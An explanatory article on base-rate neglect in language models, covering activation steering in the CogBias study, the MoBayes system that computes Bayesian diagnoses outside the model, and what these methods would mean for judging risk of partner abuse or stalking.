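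Precision matters for rare dangers because a model that rounds to the nearest 10% can't distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 4%. But a model can give precise estimates and still neglect the base rate. If its training examples came from people who read a vivid account of a partner and rated the probability of abuse, the model could learn their base rate neglect along with their judgement.

### Steering a model without retraining it

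*CogBias* tests activation steering, a method that changes a model's internal numbers while it answers. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B pairs of prompts that described the same problem. One prompt encouraged the model to rely on a mental shortcut, and the other warned against it. The researchers averaged the differences in internal numbers between the paired prompts to find a direction associated with the bias, then subtracted a multiple of that direction during later answers.

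The study reports a 26–32% reduction in biased answers with little loss of general ability in Llama, but these results come from different steering strengths. For biases of judgement, the group that includes base rate neglect, the large reduction in Llama required a strength of 2.6. The researchers tested Llama's general ability at a strength of 0.1, where its average score on 25 benchmarks hardly changed but bias fell by only about 6%.

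Qwen needed stronger steering. At a strength of 2.2, its judgement bias fell by about 13%, but its average benchmark score fell by 19 percentage points, and its score on a set of medical exam questions fell by about 50 points.

The improvement may not come from the learned direction. At a strength of 1.5, the learned direction reduced Llama's judgement bias score by 0.121, while random directions reduced it by 0.111 on average. In Qwen, random directions did slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the method may work simply by disrupting the model.

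The study's judgement items cover 30 biases, but it reports no separate steering result for base rate neglect. Its scoring could also penalise good reasoning. In one item, the model estimates the chance that a company's planned range of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed, once with and once without being told that a competitor's similar range did well. The study counts the shift between the two estimates as bias, although the competitor's success is some evidence that such products sell.

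The "biased" prompt used to define the direction told the model that earlier examples of similar situations often predict what will happen, and the "unbiased" prompt told it that they don't. A base rate summarizes what happened in similar cases, so steering away from the "biased" prompt could also make a model use base rates less.

### Moving the calculation out of the model

In MoBayes, the system built by Kesmen and colleagues, the language model handles the conversation and a separate program computes the diagnosis. The program uses a table of the prior probability of each disease and the probability of each symptom or other feature given each disease. The main version covers 49 diseases and 314 features, with probabilities calculated from about a million synthetic patient records.

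The program chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The language model puts the question into ordinary words, then classifies the patient's reply, for example as "yes" or "no", and labels how definite it is. The program then updates the probability of every disease with Bayes' rule. After a minimum number of questions, it gives a diagnosis if the probability of the leading disease passes a set threshold. If no disease passes the threshold before the questions run out, the program gives no diagnosis.

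A hedged reply counts for less than a definite one. With confidence c, between 0 and 1, the program replaces the usual likelihood with:

effective likelihood = c × P(reply | disease) + (1 − c)

The sign in the worked case has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1, so a definite "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 8. "I think so" has a confidence of 0.5, which changes the likelihoods to 0.9 and 0.55 and lowers the ratio to about 1.6.

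One simulated patient had a spontaneous pneumothorax, a lung that collapses without an injury. The patient first reported chest pain at rest, pain in the upper chest and pain that worsened with breathing. The program updated its priors with these facts, then asked 15 questions. The patient said no to chronic lung disease, recent surgery, palpitations and pain in the upper abdomen. Each "no" made the diseases that usually produce a "yes" less likely. The patient did smoke, and answered yes to the fourteenth question, about a previous collapsed lung.

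Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of patients with a collapsed lung report having had one before, compared with 0.1% of other patients. The likelihood ratio is 300, so one such answer would raise a probability of 10% to 97%. In the actual case, the program's final probability for the correct diagnosis was 99.9%.

The last question was whether the pain felt "heartbreaking", a word the patient had already used three questions earlier, when asked whether the pain was a tugging one. MoBayes takes several facts from the opening message, but after that it records only the answer to each question it asks. This could be dangerous in a conversation about abuse. If a woman answering a question about her phone mentioned that her partner had once strangled her, the program would miss the most important fact in the conversation.

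### What the separate program improved

MoBayes, which does the Bayesian calculation in a program, ranked the right disease first for 82% of 100 simulated patients when used with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The same model ranked it first for only 60% when a prompt told it to state its probabilities and update them with likelihood ratios itself.

But the test patients came from the same synthetic dataset as the table, so the program had nearly perfect statistics. A second set of 100 cases, based on medical exam questions, had no such statistics, so a language model had to write the likelihoods. MoBayes got 70% of these cases right, while the best competing system got 80%.

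Kesmen and colleagues also ran a test in which a large model wrote the table and they drew simulated patients from it. MoBayes used a smaller model from the same company for the conversation.

| Who made the diagnosis | Right disease ranked first |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 nano alone | 52% |
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4 nano | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alone | 62% |
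| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64% |

The study's conclusion that MoBayes still outperforms a language model working alone holds in this test only for the small models. The large ones did slightly better than MoBayes, at a much higher cost. With 50 patients in each group, each two-point difference represents a single patient.

MoBayes had a clear advantage when simulated patients were distrustful and withheld information. It gave a diagnosis in 96% of these cases, compared with only 36% for a language model alone, and 88% of the diagnoses MoBayes gave were right. People who are afraid of a partner may also answer briefly or reluctantly, so this advantage could matter for questions about abuse.

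The language model remained a source of error even though it no longer did the calculation. In about half of MoBayes's wrong diagnoses, the language model had repeatedly recorded features that the patient didn't have. A system for judging relationships could make the same kind of mistake by recording "he sulks when I go out" as "he stops her seeing friends".

### A table for abuse or stalking

A program like MoBayes can't neglect a base rate, because the prior is part of every calculation. Anyone can also inspect and change the prior. A domestic abuse charity could enter the rate among people who contact it, while a general chatbot could use a lower one. The rest of the table is difficult to fill in.

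The table would need the frequency of each sign in dangerous relationships and in harmless ones. Surveys of victims provide only the first. The CDC's survey is more promising because it covers both controlling behaviour and violence in the same people, but its published totals aren't enough. They show that 18.6% of women have had a partner who monitored them and that 34.0% have experienced partner violence or stalking, but not how far the two groups overlap. Monitoring could therefore be anything from worthless as evidence, if the two are unrelated, to decisive, if every monitored woman is also in the second group.

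Researchers with the individual answers could count the women who reported both monitoring and violence. They would need to check that both involved the same partner, and preferably that the monitoring came first. Even then, the figures would describe women in general, and worried women who consult a chatbot probably report more alarming behaviour from harmless partners than other women do.

A language model could write the missing figures, as in Kesmen and colleagues' test. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a table for the same 18 diseases, their probabilities for shared features had a correlation of 0.93 and differed by seven percentage points on average. Despite this close agreement, both models may have learned the same mistakes from similar texts. A seven-point difference can also matter a lot when a sign is rare in harmless cases. If 80% of dangerous partners show a sign, the likelihood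 ratio is 40 when 2% of harmless partners also show it, but only about 9 when 9% do.

MoBayes also assumes that features are independent once the disease is known. Applied to a jealous partner, it could count the same insecurity several times. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, this kind of repeated counting raised the probability of danger from 17% to 84%.

The program could avoid this error if the table listed "insecure but harmless" as a separate explanation, just as it lists separate diseases. Suppose that a fifth of harmless partners are insecure and show each sign half the time, and the rest never do. Of 9,900 harmless partners, 1,980 are insecure, and an eighth of those, or 248, show all three signs, as do 51 of the 100 dangerous partners. The probability that a partner with all three signs is dangerous is then 51/299, or 17%, even though the signs are independent within each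 group.

Another reason the table must include harmless explanations is that MoBayes can only select from the conditions listed there. Every patient in its main test had one of those conditions. A version that listed only stalking, abuse and harassment could not identify a series of meetings as a coincidence. Its threshold for declining to answer would offer some protection, but an incomplete table can still produce a confident wrong answer.

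### When fewer false alarms mean more missed dangers

*CogBias*, MoBayes and the follow-up study of Bayesian teaching did not test personal dangers. The transfer from flights to hotels is encouraging, but both tasks involve inferring preferences from choices. When someone describes a partner, the account is one-sided, the rates are uncertain, and the truth may never come out. Bayesian teaching would also need an ideal reasoner for the model to imitate, and that reasoner would need the same table of likelihoods as MoBayes. If the table had errors, the model would learn them, and they would be harder to find and correct in the model than in the table.

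A developer might skip the table and simply train a chatbot to raise fewer false alarms about relationships. Suppose that this halves the false positive rate, from 10% to 5%, but also lowers the sensitivity from 80% to 60%. For 1,000 people who ask, of whom 200 are in danger, the results would be:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In danger and flagged | 160 | 120 |
| In danger and missed | 40 | 80 |
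| Harmless and flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 75% |
| Total mistakes | 120 | 120 |

The flags would become more reliable and accuracy would stay the same, but the chatbot would miss twice as many people in danger. For this group, the training would be worthwhile only if a false alarm did more harm than a missed danger.

A test set with few dangerous cases would hide the problem. If 10 of the 1,000 people were in danger, total mistakes would fall from 101 to about 54, which would look like a large improvement. Missed dangers would rise only from two to four, a change too small to notice in most evaluations. The developer could then release the chatbot to users among whom danger is much more common.

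If most of the training examples paired a worrying account with a low probability, the model might also learn to give low probabilities to all worrying accounts, including those that describe strangulation or threats to kill. To prevent this, the examples should include common dangers as well as rare ones, and strong evidence as well as weak. A model that had learned to use base rates would raise its estimate when the stated rate went up, as well as lower it when the rate went down.
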